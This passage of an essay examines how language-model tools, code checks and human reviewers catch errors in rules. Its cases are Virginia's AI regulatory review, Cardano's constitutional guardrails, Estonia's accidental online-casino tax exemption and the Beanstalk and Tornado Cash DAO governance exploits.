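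The four configurations also found mostly different contradictions. Fifteen of the 18 real ones turned up in only one configuration, and none turned up in all four. GPT-5.2 with the detailed prompt was the most accurate, but it missed at least 13. It may have missed more, because nobody compiled a complete list of the contradictions in these policies.

Aryal and colleagues suggest combining configurations to improve coverage. That would have found all 18 contradictions, but it would also have given the reviewer all 102 false alarms. Amazon's service instead accepts only what several translations agree on. A reviewer who looked only at contradictions that two configurations reported would have seen three of the 18.

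Some of the 18 are contradictions only on a generous reading. TikTok promises in its policy not to share personal information for "cross-context behavioral advertising", which targets people based on what they do on other sites and apps. Elsewhere in the policy, it says it shares information with business partners for purposes that include advertising. Aryal and colleagues count this as a real contradiction because the second statement might cover behavioural advertising. But both statements would be true if TikTok shared data only for other kinds of advertising, so a solver would find them consistent. The model still found something that a privacy lawyer would want to look at and that a strict logical check would have missed.

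### How much work the flags would make

The same proportions give a rough idea of the workload in Virginia. The estimate transfers results from privacy policies to regulations, and two of its inputs are assumptions. Suppose the tool flags one in 100 of the 215,727 requirements left at the end of Youngkin's term, which is about 2,160 flags, and an official needs 20 minutes to find and compare the passages behind each. Reviewing them all would take 720 hours, or 18 working weeks for one person. How much that work achieves depends on the share of flags that are right:

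| Share of flags that are right | Real mismatches found | Time spent per real mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| 9.1% (GPT-5.2, short prompt) | 197 | 3 hours 40 minutes |
| 15% (all configurations together) | 324 | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 26.3% (GPT-5.2, detailed prompt) | 568 | 1 hour 16 minutes |

Even the worst of these might be worthwhile. Eighteen weeks of work is modest when spread over dozens of agencies, and reading all 215,727 requirements at 20 minutes each would take one person more than 30 years.

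The true figures could be better or worse. They could be better because comparing a fine in a regulation with a fine in a statute is a narrower task than searching a document for anything that clashes, and language models tend to do better on narrow tasks. When Aryal and colleagues asked whether the privacy policies contained the disclosures that an article of European data protection law requires, the best configuration scored 94% on a measure that combines missed items and false alarms. Vulcan also built a system for the purpose, whereas Aryal and colleagues used single prompts. The figures could be worse because the pilot ran on mid-2025 models, and because the privacy policies had no missing citations to cause false alarms.

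The officials who check the flags will make mistakes too. The two researchers disagreed on about one in ten of the reported contradictions before discussing their differences, and only about one in seven was real.

### The rules that nobody flags

A reviewer who rejects five or six flags for every one she upholds may start to reject them too quickly. The unflagged rules are probably a bigger risk, because she has no reason to read them. If she assumes the tool has cleared every rule it didn't flag, a missed mismatch becomes harder to find than it was before the tool was used, when no one claimed the rules had been checked.

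The older software in the privacy study shows how misleading a clean result can be. PolicyLint, a specialised tool that predates large language models, reported no contradictions in nine of the ten policies and five false ones in the tenth. Poligraph, which filters PolicyLint's results, correctly removed those five. Together, the two tools therefore reported no contradictions in any of the ten policies, although the language models later found 18.

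In Route Fifty's *Virginia looks to AI to 'supercharge' streamlining regulatory requirements*, Bull says that agency staff will make the final decision about each change. Changing a regulation normally also requires public notice and a chance to comment, so several people can catch a wrong flag before it does harm. No such process applies to a rule that the tool overlooks, because nobody has to defend leaving it alone. Bull also told VPM News that AI would allow the state to use much smaller teams. Smaller teams have less time for rules that the tool didn't flag.

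The office's report describes no test of how officials responded to the tool, but a basic one would have been easy to run. The office could have altered copies of some regulations, for example by changing a lawful $200 fine to $300, and counted how many of the altered rules the tool flagged. It could then have given the rules the tool missed to two groups of reviewers and told only one group that the tool had found no problem. If that group had caught fewer errors, its reviewers would have been relying on the tool too much.

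Checking a random sample of unflagged rules would also help. If one in 100 of them contained a mismatch, the chance of finding none in a sample of 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a clean sample would be fairly good evidence that the true rate was below 1%. Checking 300 rules at 20 minutes each would take 100 hours. But the estimate above leaves more than 213,000 requirements unflagged, and a 1% rate among those would mean over 2,100 mismatches. The office would need a much larger sample to show that the whole code was nearly free of them.

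### The officials' case and the problem of interpretation

Bull's main argument for the tool is speed. He writes that AI can do in hours what would take a person months or years, and that officials can review its output far faster than they could produce the same analysis. He described the tool to VPM News as "another set of eyes". According to his office, before the pilot agencies had often skipped the four-year reviews that the law requires, or declared their rules still necessary without any real analysis. A tool that finds a quarter of the mismatches is a large improvement over no review, as long as nobody assumes that the rules it doesn't flag are consistent with the statutes.

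Jones goes further. He told Reason that the tool is neutral and called it "an administrative lawyer in a box" that finds the law behind a regulation and determines whether it is still valid. That description is fair when the task is to find a repealed statute or a fine of the wrong amount. But lawyers often disagree about whether a regulation goes beyond its statute because they disagree about what the statute means.

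Bull's examples range from specific instructions to broad ones. A statute may tell an agency to charge a $100 fee, to charge a fee without giving an amount, or to regulate chemical emissions "to promote the public interest". No theory of interpretation is needed to see that $200 exceeds $100. But a solver couldn't settle whether a particular limit on emissions promotes the public interest, just as it couldn't settle the meaning of section 121.

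Virginia didn't use the tool to judge whether a statute gives an agency too much power, but Bull suggests that federal agencies could try something close to that. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the US Supreme Court ended the practice by which federal judges deferred to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. Bull proposes having a model assess, from the perspective of a regulatory lawyer or an appeals judge, how far a regulation has departed from its statute. He concedes that there are few decisions for it to learn from so far. Even with many more, the model would only predict what a court might decide, and the agency would still have to choose a reading and defend it. The exercise might be more useful if the model also generated arguments for the agency's side, because an official who found both sides strong would at least know that the question was open.

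The tool also compares Virginia's rules with those of other states, and these findings are about policy. Bull mentions that Virginia requires 1,000 hours of training for cosmetologists while another state might require only 800. That could be a good reason to reduce the hours, but it doesn't show whether the board had the authority to require 1,000. A busy official with a reduction target could easily confuse policy findings with legal ones if both appear in the same report.

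Coglianese told VPM News that governments should test several models, or several versions of one, and monitor them more closely when the consequences are greater. In the privacy study, four configurations produced largely different lists of contradictions from the same ten documents. If versions of Virginia's tool disagreed as much about which rules lacked authority, officials would need to know that before they repealed any.

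## Cardano's constitution: some constraints checked by code, the rest by a committee

Virginia used language models to find both wrong fines and requirements with no basis in a statute. Cardano, a blockchain whose users vote on changes under a written constitution, divides the work by type of constraint. Code that uses no AI checks certain proposals against numerical limits before anyone votes. An elected committee judges whether proposals respect the rest of the constitution.

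Cardano is a blockchain, a record of transactions that many computers maintain together so that no single company controls it. Owners of its currency, ada, vote in proportion to their holdings, either directly or through representatives. *CIP-1694*, the founding design for this voting system, also gives votes to the operators who run the network's main computers and to a Constitutional Committee. At least two of these three groups must approve a proposal. The system started in September 2024, and according to Cardano, an upgrade on 29 January 2025 made every type of proposal available.

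*Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (Talmon and Elem, 2026) lists seven types of governance action. The three that matter most here are parameter updates, which change settings such as fees; treasury withdrawals, which spend money from the common fund; and hard forks, which upgrade the software in a way the whole network must adopt.

### A script that runs before the vote

In a security analysis of the design, Hammond discusses a proposal to reduce the maximum block size to zero. A block is a batch of transactions, and votes are submitted in transactions. If that proposal passed, nobody could record another vote to reverse it.

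Cardano's constitution guards against such mistakes with an appendix of numbered rules called guardrails. One of them forbids setting the maximum block size below 24,576 bytes. A program called the guardrails script runs when somebody submits a proposal, and the network rejects the proposal if it breaks a limit the script can check.

The treasury cut is a good example. The network regularly pays rewards to owners who "stake" their ada, which means committing it to support the network. Before paying them, it takes a share for the treasury. If *t* is that share, the two main guardrails are:

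- TC-01: *t* ≥ 0.1
- TC-02: *t* ≤ 0.3

A proposal to set *t* to 0.05 breaks TC-01, so the network rejects it. A proposal to set *t* to 0.1 is exactly on the limit and passes. The script doesn't need a solver, because it only has to compare the single number in the proposal with the limits. Since the proposal allows only one value for *t*, being consistent with the limits is the same as complying with them.

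The constitution also contains ten broad principles, called tenets. Tenet 9 requires fair and impartial treatment of all users, taking into account what the community wants and the blockchain's long-term viability. Suppose someone proposes lowering *t* from 0.2 to 0.1. People who stake would receive 90% of the rewards instead of 80%, a rise of 12.5%, while the treasury's share would halve. Users who depend on projects that the treasury pays for might well call that unfair. A programmer could write a formula for fairness, such as a maximum loss for any group, but people would then argue about whether it was the right formula.

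### What the labels mean

Each guardrail has a label that shows whether the script can enforce it. The current appendix, which took effect in late January 2026, contains 157 guardrails:

| Label | Meaning | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| (y) | The script can enforce it | 89 | The treasury cut must be at least 10% |
| (x) | The script can't enforce it | 50 | Detailed tests must confirm the effect of a change in block size |
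| (~) | The script can't enforce it now, but changes to the software could make that possible | 18 | The maximum transaction size must not decrease |

The script can therefore enforce 57% of the guardrails, but this figure overstates its coverage. Twenty of the 89 add nothing at present, because a stricter guardrail on the same parameter already implies them. For example, one forbids a negative treasury cut, which TC-01 already rules out. Intersect, the organisation that maintains these rules, explains the overlap in its *Technical Rationale for Guardrails*, written for an earlier interim constitution. If the community later relaxed the stricter limit, the weaker one would still prevent an absurd value.

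Code could check some of the rules labelled (x). For 27 of the 50, the stated reason for the label is the word "should", which marks a recommendation. For example, the script refuses a maximum committee term of more than 293 epochs (about four years, at five days per epoch). The appendix also recommends a maximum of 220 epochs, which code could check just as easily. But a script can only accept or refuse, so enforcing the recommendation would make it binding.

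The script can't enforce 14 of the 18 (~) guardrails for a more mundane reason. It has no access to the current parameter values, so it can't enforce a rule that compares a new value with the old one or with another setting. For example, the appendix allows a maximum block size as low as 24,576 bytes and a maximum transaction size as high as 32,768 bytes. Two proposals could each pass and together permit transactions that don't fit in any block. A written guardrail forbids this combination, but people have to check for it.

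### Two defaults

The constitution also gives the script two opposite defaults for parameters that have no limits it can check.

The script must refuse any change to a parameter that the appendix doesn't name. AWS likewise refuses any request that no statement in its access policies allows. Intersect calls this the conservative choice, because it stops anyone from changing a setting that the drafters overlooked. It also forces the community to write guardrails for any new parameter that an upgrade introduces. But even a harmless and urgent change has to wait until an amendment adds the parameter to the appendix.

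If the appendix names a parameter but has no guardrail for it that the script can check, the script must let every change through. This currently applies to only one parameter, the set of cost models, which determine the base cost of each operation in Plutus, Cardano's language for programs that run on the blockchain. The appendix has four guardrails for cost models, including one that requires developers to set the values by measuring performance on a standard computer, but the script enforces none of them. Intersect's reason for letting changes through by default is that the script shouldn't impose conditions that the guardrails don't contain. Otherwise, the programmers who write the script could add constraints that nobody had voted for.

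A pass therefore means different things for different parameters. For the treasury cut, it means the new value is between 10% and 30%. For the cost models, it means only that the parameter is on the list, and the new values could be badly wrong. Voters who find both passes equally reassuring will trust the second too much.

### Which proposals the script tests

The constitution contradicts itself about which proposals the script checks. The definition of "Guardrails Script" in its appendix mentions hard forks and parameter updates, but the section on automated checking says the script affects only parameter updates and treasury withdrawals.

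The second version is almost certainly right. cardano-c's *Parameter Change Action*, the documentation for a programming library, gives parameter updates and treasury withdrawals as examples of what the script constrains, and Intersect's test plan lists the same two. None of the eight guardrails on hard forks has a (y) label. According to the section on automated checking, hard forks are left out because a faulty script could otherwise block every future upgrade and deadlock the network. The definition looks like a drafting mistake, but it probably does little harm because the software runs the script on the same proposals however the definition is worded.

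Treasury withdrawals matter more. The script runs on withdrawals, but all three guardrails for them have an (x) label, so the appendix gives the script no limit to enforce. A withdrawal that passes the script could still exceed the spending limit or lack a proper justification. Attackers have emptied the common funds of other blockchain projects through formally valid votes, and on Cardano the voters have to prevent this.

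### When the code and the text disagree

Each guardrail that the script enforces exists in both English and code. If the two versions differ, Article I of the constitution gives priority to the deployed code until a vote replaces it. The committee is supposed to encourage such a vote.

This rule makes sense because every computer on the network has to agree on whether a submission is valid, which they can do by running the same code. People often disagree about what an English sentence means. Anyone can also test a draft against the script in advance, without worrying that somebody will later find a different meaning in the text.

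An error in translating the constitution into code can become part of the constitution. Suppose a programmer enters the minimum treasury cut as 0.01 instead of 0.1. A proposal to set the cut to 0.05 would then pass the script. The written TC-01 would still forbid this, but the deployed version prevails, so the committee couldn't reject the proposal for breaking TC-01. It would need another ground, such as the long-term sustainability of the blockchain.

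The constitution requires any new script to be consistent with its text. But that guardrail has an (x) label, so people have to find any mistake by reading or testing the script before they adopt it. Correcting the script afterwards, like amending the constitution, takes a vote with the support of at least 65% of the active voting stake. Holders of a little over 35% could block the correction if they liked the error's effect.

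Applying whichever version is stricter would probably be safer, and this is already the appendix's rule for overlapping guardrails. If the code is stricter than the text, the network rejects the proposal whatever the text allows, so the code prevails in practice. If the code is more lenient, the committee votes on the proposal later and could apply the written limit. But proposers could then no longer rely on passing the code's check, even for numerical limits.

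### The Constitutional Committee

The committee votes only on whether a proposal is constitutional. Proposals need its approval to take effect, except for votes of no confidence in the committee and changes to its membership. Its members are individuals or organisations, and each has one vote. In the 2026 election that Intersect organised, voters chose candidates for four seats with terms of about two years, according to the appointment proposal listed on CardanoCube, a website that tracks Cardano's votes.

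A member who votes that a proposal is unconstitutional must cite the specific article or guardrail it breaches. The citation is less conclusive than a solver's counterexample, but it gives the proposer something definite to answer. HLabs' *Response To Eastern Cardano Council's NO Vote on Constitutionality* disputes one committee member's vote against the group's 2026 budget request. The council's only objection was that Article II requires such a request to set aside ada for audits and oversight, and this one did not, so HLabs could focus its reply on that provision.

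Members who vote in favour don't have the same duty under the constitution. The committee has to publish its decisions, but a member can approve a proposal without explaining why it satisfies each provision. If the committee wrongly approves a proposal, there may be no reasoning for anyone to examine, as with the rules that Virginia's tool didn't flag.

A committee can also fail to function. Bitcoinist's *Cardano Breaks Governance Deadlock With New Constitutional Committee* reports that a committee with too few members could not approve key proposals until voters restored it to seven. The blockchain kept running normally in the meantime.

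### A tax cut within the limits

On 13 February 2025, somebody submitted the proposal used as an example above, to lower the treasury cut from 20% to 10%. The new value was the minimum that TC-01 allows, and the proposal went to a vote. According to CardanoCube, two of the seven committee members voted that it was constitutional and five that it wasn't.

The proposer argued that the constitution "explicitly permits treasury cuts between 10% and 30%". But the guardrails only forbid values outside that range. A change within it can still be unconstitutional, because a proposal also has to satisfy the rest of the constitution.

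In *Decrease Treasury Tax from 20% to 10%*, the Cardano Foundation, which was a committee member at the time, accepts that the new rate was within the numerical range. It voted against the proposal for two other reasons:

- The proposal had no plan for reversing the change. The appendix requires a specific plan for each parameter change, including how to recover from a disastrous failure.
- The proposal hadn't gone through enough technical review. The constitution required "sufficient technical review and scrutiny as mandated by the Guardrails".

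Readers on Cardano's forum disputed both points. One argued that the guardrails don't mandate a review for this parameter, so the duty doesn't apply. The Foundation replied that the guardrails set goals for all economic parameters, and that the proposal gave no substantial evidence of meeting them. Another reader thought that the plan for reversing the change would simply be to raise the rate again. In a later reply, someone agreed with that reader and warned that a committee can block anything by asking for more evidence.

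The objection about the missing plan is the stronger of the two. The requirement covers "each parameter change", and the proposal included only a suggestion that the community could introduce a review mechanism later, though a short addition might have fixed this. The objection about technical review depends on whether "as mandated by the Guardrails" limits the duty to cases where a guardrail requires a review, and the sentence can be read either way. But the Foundation's doubts about the evidence are understandable, because the proposal relied mainly on a rising ada price to keep the treasury funded.

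The requirement for a plan has no label because it appears in a general section of the appendix, not in the numbered list. It isn't one of the 157 guardrails counted above, so someone who checked a proposal against every labelled guardrail would miss it.

The representatives' vote decided the outcome, not the committee's verdict. Cexplorer's *the community categorically refused to reduce the tax from 20 to 10* reports that representatives with 24.3% of the active voting stake supported the proposal, far below the 66.67% it needed. The proposal expired on 15 March 2025. The case shows that committee members can disagree about a proposal that the script has passed, but it doesn't show whether the committee would still reject a change that most voters wanted.

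### Checking the documents behind a proposal

Another proposal was meant to update the cost models for version 3 of Plutus, but because of a problem with the submission, it contained no parameter changes. The Cardano Atlantic Council, a committee member made up of several people, judged it unconstitutional by six votes to none because its content contradicted its stated purpose. An empty proposal can't exceed a limit on changes, so it passes a check of those limits, and somebody had to compare the description with the data to find the contradiction.

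The current constitution requires proposers to publish a document explaining each proposal and to record a hash of it on the blockchain. A hash is a short code calculated from the document's contents, so it no longer matches if anyone alters the text. People can use it to confirm that they are reading the original document, but not that the document describes the change correctly.

A more recent proposal, about the minimum size of the committee, needs both kinds of checking. On CardanoCube, the proposal states that the new value is between three and ten, as the guardrails require. It also states that the idea was published at least 90 days earlier, that technical experts reviewed it and that the community could reverse the change. The script can verify only the first claim, so someone has to check the others, for example by looking for the earlier publication and the review.

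Some of this work is closer to clerical checking than to constitutional judgement. A reviewer has to check whether a funding request includes money for audits, whether a change comes with a plan for reversing it, and whether the numbers in the explanation match those in the proposal. Software could compare the numbers, and a language model could look for missing passages before the committee votes. The model would make mistakes, but a person could check each flag quickly. The committee would still have to decide whether a plan is good enough and whether a change treats users fairly.

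### A limit that might not exist

The constitution allows treasury withdrawals only when a Net Change Limit is in force. This limit is the maximum that may leave the treasury in a given period. In March 2026, committee members disagreed about whether a limit was in force.

The appendix requires delegated representatives with more than 50% of the active voting stake to agree to the limit in a vote on the blockchain. Elsewhere, the constitution requires the committee to approve nearly every proposal that takes effect on the blockchain. The community had used "info actions" to set such limits. An info action records a decision without changing the software, so it is unclear whether the committee must approve one. CardanoCube (2026) lists an info action from January 2026. According to its text, the representatives' majority is enough, and committee members are invited only to give an opinion.

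The disputed limit was 350 million ada. In a discussion under Eastern Cardano Council's *Net Change Limit Status*, another committee member, Ace Alliance, agreed that the vote had fallen short of the 67% approval required from the committee. But it argued that the limit should still count as in force, because punishing the community for the committee's failure to coordinate would be unjust. Another reader told the Eastern Cardano Council that if it believed there was no limit, it should abstain on every withdrawal until voters had set a new one. The council was still deliberating on 18 March, according to its *Further Statement on the Net Change Limit* (2026).

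Better code could enforce a spending limit once everyone agrees on the number, but it couldn't determine whether the 350 million limit had become law. The committee members first had to decide whose approval the constitution required, while people were already asking for the money.

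## Estonia's gambling tax: a consistent law that did not say what parliament meant

In December 2025 Estonia's parliament, the Riigikogu, passed a tax act with an extra word that meant online casinos owed no tax on games of chance in January and February 2026. Nobody is known to have run an automated check on the bill, so this case is about what different checks would have found. Even a perfect translation of the act into logic would have reproduced the mistake, because it was a specification error.

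### One added word

Estonia taxes remote gambling, most of it online, on the money operators keep after paying out prizes. Section 1 of the Riigikogu's *Gambling Tax Act* (2009) lists what the state taxes, and section 6 sets the rates. Clause 5 of section 1 covers both games of chance, such as slot machines, and games of skill.

Accounts of the 2025 reform disagree about whether parliament wanted to raise or lower the tax. *From Slip-Up to Solution*, an article about an AI tool that the mistake inspired, describes the reform as an increase. The legal texts show a cut. Both kinds of remote game were taxed at 6% in 2025, according to the Estonian Tax and Customs Board's *Gambling tax*. The December act, the Riigikogu's *Hasartmänguseaduse ja teiste seaduste muutmise seadus* (2025), set 5.5% for 2026, 5% for 2027, 4.5% for 2028 and 4% from 2029. *Finance minister, Eesti 200 MP blame officials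 for online casino tax mixup*, from the public broadcaster's ERR News, also describes the aim as a gradual reduction from 6% to 4%. The reform replaced an earlier plan to raise the rate to 7%, according to SBC News' *Estonia gambling tax cut splits liberal coalition* (2025), and that plan may be the source of the confusion.

That earlier increase was already law and due to take effect in 2026, so the drafters put the 2026 rate in a separate section that rewrote the pending increase. There they set the tax at 5.5% of the *game-of-skill* amount under clause 5. For the later years they wrote only "the amount" under clause 5, which includes games of chance. The drafters had added a word to the 2026 text (*osavusmängu*, "of a game of skill"), though English-language reports often describe "games of chance" as missing from it.

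It isn't clear how the word got there. Tanel Tein, the member of parliament who led the reform, told ERR that a comment from the finance ministry introduced it in September 2025, a correction removed it in November and the second-reading version restored it. The published documents support only part of this. The word is already in the bill of 23 September, the Riigikogu's *Hasartmänguseaduse, hasartmängumaksu seaduse, hasartmängumaksu seaduse muutmise seaduse ja kultuurkapitali seaduse muutmise seadus* (2025). But none of the 32 amendments in the finance committee's list for the second reading, the Riigikogu's *Muudatusettepanekute loetelu hasartmänguseaduse, hasartmängumaksu seaduse, hasartmängumaksu seaduse muutmise seaduse ja kultuurkapitali seaduse* (2025), changes that clause. If somebody did remove the word, they presumably did so in a working draft.

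The committee read other parts of the bill closely enough to change an "and" to an "or" in a rule about grants. It also dropped three proposals because it couldn't analyse them properly before the deadline. Finance minister Jürgen Ligi told ERR that the bill had skipped the usual rounds of approval, which made such mistakes more likely.

Aivar Kokk, a committee member from the opposition party Isamaa, alerted ERR to the exemption in January, according to SBC News' *Estonia inadvertently abolishes online casino tax* (2026). SoloAzar's *Estonia Faces Revenue Loss After Tax Law Error Leaves Online Casinos Untaxed* (2026) reports that he said the issue had already come up in the committee's discussions. By then the tax board had copied the mistake into its list of rates for 2026. The list, last updated on 6 January, gives 5.5% for remote games of skill and no rate for ordinary remote games of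 chance.

Parliament passed the correction on 10 February. The Riigikogu's *Hasartmängumaksu seaduse muutmise seadus* (2026) deletes the one word with effect from 1 March.

### What the mistake cost

The correction was not retroactive, and the government did not pursue tax for January and February. SBC News' *Estonia adopts rapid-fire changes to fix iGaming tax loophole* (2026) puts the amount at risk at around €4 million, while *From Slip-Up to Solution* gives €2 million a month. The two figures agree if the exemption lasted two months.

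The estimates of lost revenue may be slightly high. The official forecast for remote gambling tax in 2026 was €26.8 million, or €2.2 million a month, but that seems to include online sports betting, which parliament continued to tax. Some operators also offered to keep paying. The finance ministry replied that such payments couldn't legally count as tax, according to Focus Gaming News' *Estonia to fix accidental elimination of gambling tax* (2026).

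The Riigikogu's administration dismissed a long-serving adviser over the error. She planned to challenge the decision in court, as SBC News' *Estonia adviser who was axed after Gambling Tax Act misstep to appeal* (2026) reports.

The intended tax cut may cost more than the mistake in the law. Its sponsors expected lower rates to attract foreign casinos and increase revenue. The finance ministry warned that if the casinos didn't come, the cut would cost about €6 million in 2026, rising to €13 million in 2029. None had entered the market by June 2026, and the prime minister ordered an early review, according to SBC News' *Estonia PM calls on review of iGaming tax reduction* (2026).

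### Why a contradiction check passes the act

Let *r* be the tax rate on a remote game in a given year. The act's clauses then become:

- 2026: if the game is one of skill, *r* = 5.5%
- 2027: if the game is one of chance or skill, *r* = 5%
- 2028: if the game is one of chance or skill, *r* = 4.5%
- From 2029: if the game is one of chance or skill, *r* = 4%

A solver can satisfy all four formulas, for example with a game of skill taxed at 5.5% in 2026 and an online slot machine taxed at 0%. It could also choose 40% for the slot machine in 2026, since no formula covers it. Nothing in the act forbids a zero tax, and no game has two rates in the same year. A search for rules that can never apply finds nothing either, because remote games of skill exist. In practice, operators paid no tax on a game without a rate.

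This result depends partly on how the translator reads § 1, under which gambling tax "is charged on" remote games of chance. If the translator writes this as a rule that the tax on every listed game is more than zero, and adds that the tax on a game without a rate is zero, the two rules contradict each other for a slot machine in 2026. But the translator could just as reasonably treat § 1 as a list that has no effect until § 6 supplies a rate.

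One existing rule might have stopped the December act for a reason unrelated to its error. Estonia's Taxation Act normally requires at least six months between passing a tax law and applying it, and the act took effect after four weeks. But the correction took effect after less than three weeks, so a filter that strictly enforced the six months would have blocked it too. Tein argued in the memorandum to the correction, the Riigikogu's *Seletuskiri hasartmängumaksu seaduse muutmise seaduse eelnõu juurde* (2026), that fixing an error justified the short notice.

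### Requiring a rate for every game

A completeness check tests whether the rules cover every case they should. Here the fixed constraint would be that every game listed in § 1 has a rate in § 6 in every year. The solver would search for a listed game and a year with no rate, and would find an online slot machine in 2026. The corrected act would pass, because its eight rates cover everything in the ten clauses of § 1.

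The check has to examine the contents of each clause. A simpler program that only confirmed that § 6 refers to every clause of § 1 would pass the faulty text, because that text does refer to clause 5.

Parliament's legal staff or the finance ministry would have to write the rule that everything on the list needs a rate. They could write it once and apply it to many taxes, since the statute already contains the list. If parliament wanted to exempt a game, the drafters would have to write "0%", which would also make the exemption easier for members to notice. But the check relies on the list being right. If the drafters had also removed games of chance from § 1, the list and the rates would have matched, and the check would have missed the mistake.

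### Comparing the years

The solver could also compare the games covered in 2026 with those covered in 2027, much as AWS compares two versions of an access policy, and it would return the same slot machine. Even a simple text comparison would have shown that the 2026 clause contained an extra word.

A difference between two years may be intentional. The sponsors wanted to attract foreign operators, and could conceivably have done so with a tax-free first year. Somebody who knows the policy, here Tein or his co-sponsors, has to state that only the percentage should change from year to year.

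The choice of years to compare also matters. If the drafters had put the stray word into all four clauses, comparing them with each other would have missed it, but comparing them with the 2025 law, which taxed both kinds of game, would still have exposed the change.

### Comparing the text with its stated purpose

In the explanatory memorandum to the original bill, the Riigikogu's *Hasartmänguseaduse, hasartmängumaksu seaduse, hasartmängumaksu seaduse muutmise seaduse ja Eesti Kultuurkapitali seaduse muutmise*, the sponsors wrote that the bill would lower the tax on both remote games of chance and remote games of skill. A person or a language model comparing the 2026 clause with that sentence could have noticed that the clause covered only one of the two.

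This comparison can use the sponsors' existing statement of intent, but they have to keep it up to date. Their memorandum also promised a way to suspend gambling permits, which the committee later dropped for lack of time. Anyone who compared the final act with the original memorandum would mistake that deliberate omission for an error.

One mismatch in the committee's own list is harder to explain. An amendment gives the finance ministry until 1 February 2029 to review the reform, but according to the note beneath it, the review should happen after one year, by 1 February 2027. The final act has the 2029 date. A comparison can detect the mismatch, but only the committee can say which date it wanted.

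### Running cases with known answers

Programmers often test software by running it on examples whose answers they already know. The same method works for a tax law. Suppose an operator has €100,000 left from one remote game in one month after paying out prizes:

| Game and month | Tax the sponsors intended | Tax under the December text |
|---|---|---|
| Slot machine, December 2025 | €6,000 | €6,000 |
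| Game of skill, January 2026 | €5,500 | €5,500 |
| Slot machine, January 2026 | €5,500 | No rate |
| Slot machine, January 2027 | €5,000 | €5,000 |

Only one of the four cases exposes the mistake, so a tester who tried only a game of skill in 2026 would have missed it. A solver can generate cases, as Amazon's service does, but a person still has to supply the intended answers. A tax official would be a good choice, as long as they work from the policy and not the draft. An official who calculated the answers from the faulty clause would expect no tax on the slot machine, and the test would pass.

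The tax board already had something close to a set of intended answers in its computer systems, which apply the same logic to both kinds of remote game, according to the memorandum to the correction. Comparing the tax those systems would charge with the tax the new text required might have revealed the problem before January.

### A tool built in a day

Luukas Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, read about the mistake in the news and wondered whether AI would have caught it. *From Slip-Up to Solution* reports that he gave the existing law and the amendment to Claude and Gemini, language models from Anthropic and Google, and asked whether they were inconsistent. Both models found the problem immediately.

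GPT-4o had failed to find the conflict in section 121 when asked a similarly broad question. But Ilves used newer models, and the error was easier to find because the same act contained the correct wording for three other years. He also already knew which law had a mistake in it.

The next day he built a tool called Apsakaleidja, roughly "slip-up finder", in three or four hours with an AI coding service. It downloads every draft bill from parliament's public database and uses a language model to look for inconsistencies, missing references, ambiguous wording and unintended consequences. The model also rates how serious each problem is.

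The tool has less to work with than Ilves gave the two chatbots, because it analyses only the bill, not the existing law. For the gambling bill, it could have compared the 2026 clause with the later ones. It couldn't have compared the rates with the full list in § 1, because that list was only in the existing act.

Ilves built the tool in response to Kokk's report of the casino exemption, though Tech Policy Press' *Governments Are Using AI to Draft Legislation* gives the impression that the tool exposed the exemption. The article also quotes the prime minister, Kristen Michal, who has encouraged parliament to consider using AI to avoid such errors.

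Some evidence suggests that the tool can find errors nobody knew about. Officials told Ilves that they had used it to find and correct new slip-ups in bills they were working on. But *From Slip-Up to Solution* doesn't identify those bills, count the corrections or give a rate of false alarms. Ilves concedes that some of the problems rated "high risk" are "very pedantic". He has considered automatically emailing committee chairs about serious flags, though the chairs might soon ignore pedantic ones.

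A better test would take fairly little work. Someone could collect recent acts that parliament later had to correct, run the tool on the original bills and count how many of the mistakes it finds. Officials could then judge whether the other problems it flags are real.

The version of a bill that the tool reads also matters. If Tein's account is right, a check in November, while the word was out of the text, would have found nothing wrong with the clause. The check would have had to run again on the version members were about to vote on.

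## Beanstalk and Tornado Cash: harmful proposals that were formally valid

The extra word in Estonia's tax act was probably an accident. In blockchain-based organisations, people have deliberately written proposals that do something other than what they describe, and these proposals have passed under the voting rules.

Such an organisation is called a DAO, short for decentralised autonomous organisation. Its members vote with tokens, which in most cases anyone can buy. A proposal usually contains a description in ordinary language and a program. If the proposal wins enough votes, the blockchain runs the program, which can move the organisation's money or change its rules. Software counts the votes, but nothing in the process compares the program with the description.

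### Beanstalk, April 2022

Beanstalk issued Bean, a digital currency that was supposed to stay at one dollar. On 17 April 2022 an attacker pushed through two proposals described as donations to Ukraine, according to Chain Bulletin's *Beanstalk Farms Loses $182M Following Exploit*. The proposals sent Beanstalk users' deposits to the attacker, although a Ukrainian donation wallet did receive $250,000.

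*Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), a report by the developers, Beanstalk Farms, puts the theft at about $77 million, not counting Beans, Beanstalk's own currency. The better-known figure of $182 million is an estimate by the security firm PeckShield, which put the attacker's gain at only about $80 million (Morris, *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto*, 2022). Much of the difference is probably the loss in Beans, which were worth about 6.5 cents each two days after the attack.

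The proposals went through an emergency route and met both of its conditions, which the security firm Halborn describes as a two-thirds vote and a 24-hour wait. But the attacker had borrowed the controlling stake (Schneier, 2022, *Clever Cryptocurrency Theft*), and no rule required voters to hold their stake for a minimum time. The rules also allowed the transfer to follow the vote immediately, so members had no chance to react to the result.

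The developers shut off voting, paused the system and offered the attacker 10% of the money for returning the rest. A fundraising campaign to replace the stolen deposits began in June, according to Beanstalk's *Barn*, and Beanstalk reopened in August. The campaign raised only $10 million, according to Web3 is Going Just Great's *Beanstalk Farms comes back for round two after $182 million exploit*. Control passed to a shared wallet, announced in May by Beanstalk Farms (2022) and held by nine community members and contributors. Binding votes on the blockchain would return only after the developers had a safe and fully audited way to hold them.

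### Tornado Cash, May 2023

Tornado Cash mixes its users' cryptocurrency so that outsiders can't easily trace it. On 20 May 2023 its members approved a proposal whose stated purpose, according to the technology writer Molly White, was to penalise participants who cheated. The proposer claimed it worked the same way as an earlier proposal that had passed. But it contained an extra function, which the proposer used to create 1.2 million votes for themselves, as The Block's *Attacker uses malicious proposal to take over Tornado Cash governance* (2023) reports. The legitimate members had about 700,000 votes.

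The attacker took 483,000 of the voting tokens. According to The Block's *Tornado Cash DAO passes attacker's proposal to hand back control* (2023), they sold most of them for about $890,000 in another currency and kept tokens worth $160,000. Nearly all the money that users were mixing remained inaccessible to the attacker. The token's price fell by almost half in a day.

The attacker then proposed to give control back. That proposal passed on 26 May by 517,000 votes to zero, and members regained control once the network executed it, according to ForkLog. They were lucky, because the attacker had 1.2 million votes and could have kept outvoting them.

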